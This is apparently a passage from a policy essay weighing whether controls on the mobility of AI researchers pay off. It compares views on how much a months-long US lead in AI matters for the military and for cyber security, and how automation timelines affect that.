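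Automation could shorten the delay from a mobility control and still make the control matter more. Suppose automation cuts the people's share from 30% to 10%, so that a control that stops half of it adds 0.2 months of delay instead of 0.7. In Gan's scenario, 0.2 months at the end is worth 7% of the scale, about seven times what 0.7 months was worth at the start. But this result depends on his assumption that research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute, and it would disappear if progress stayed steady.

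Some people doubt the value of a short lead because a country needs time to use a new capability. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless for the armed forces, because they take far longer to adopt new technology. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* treats countries only months apart as in a dead heat and argues that the speed of progress matters more. Anyone who accepts that should be wary of giving up 2% of the US pace to add three weeks to the lag. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, adds that AI has no finish line and that countries have usually copied one another's weapons quickly.

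Others think months do matter. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, as saying that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts". Anthropic argues that a government could put a new capability for finding software flaws or choosing targets into use within weeks. In its best example, which is from cyber security, the makers of the Firefox browser had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Defenders who get such a model first can repair flaws before attackers find them, so an extra three weeks has some value in cyber security, but almost none for an army that needs years to buy and test new equipment.

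If automation comes soon, controls that take years to work will miss the period when a lead matters most. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, about three years before a student whom the United States turns away in late 2026 would have finished a doctorate. Limits on staff access inside the labs could still take effect in time.
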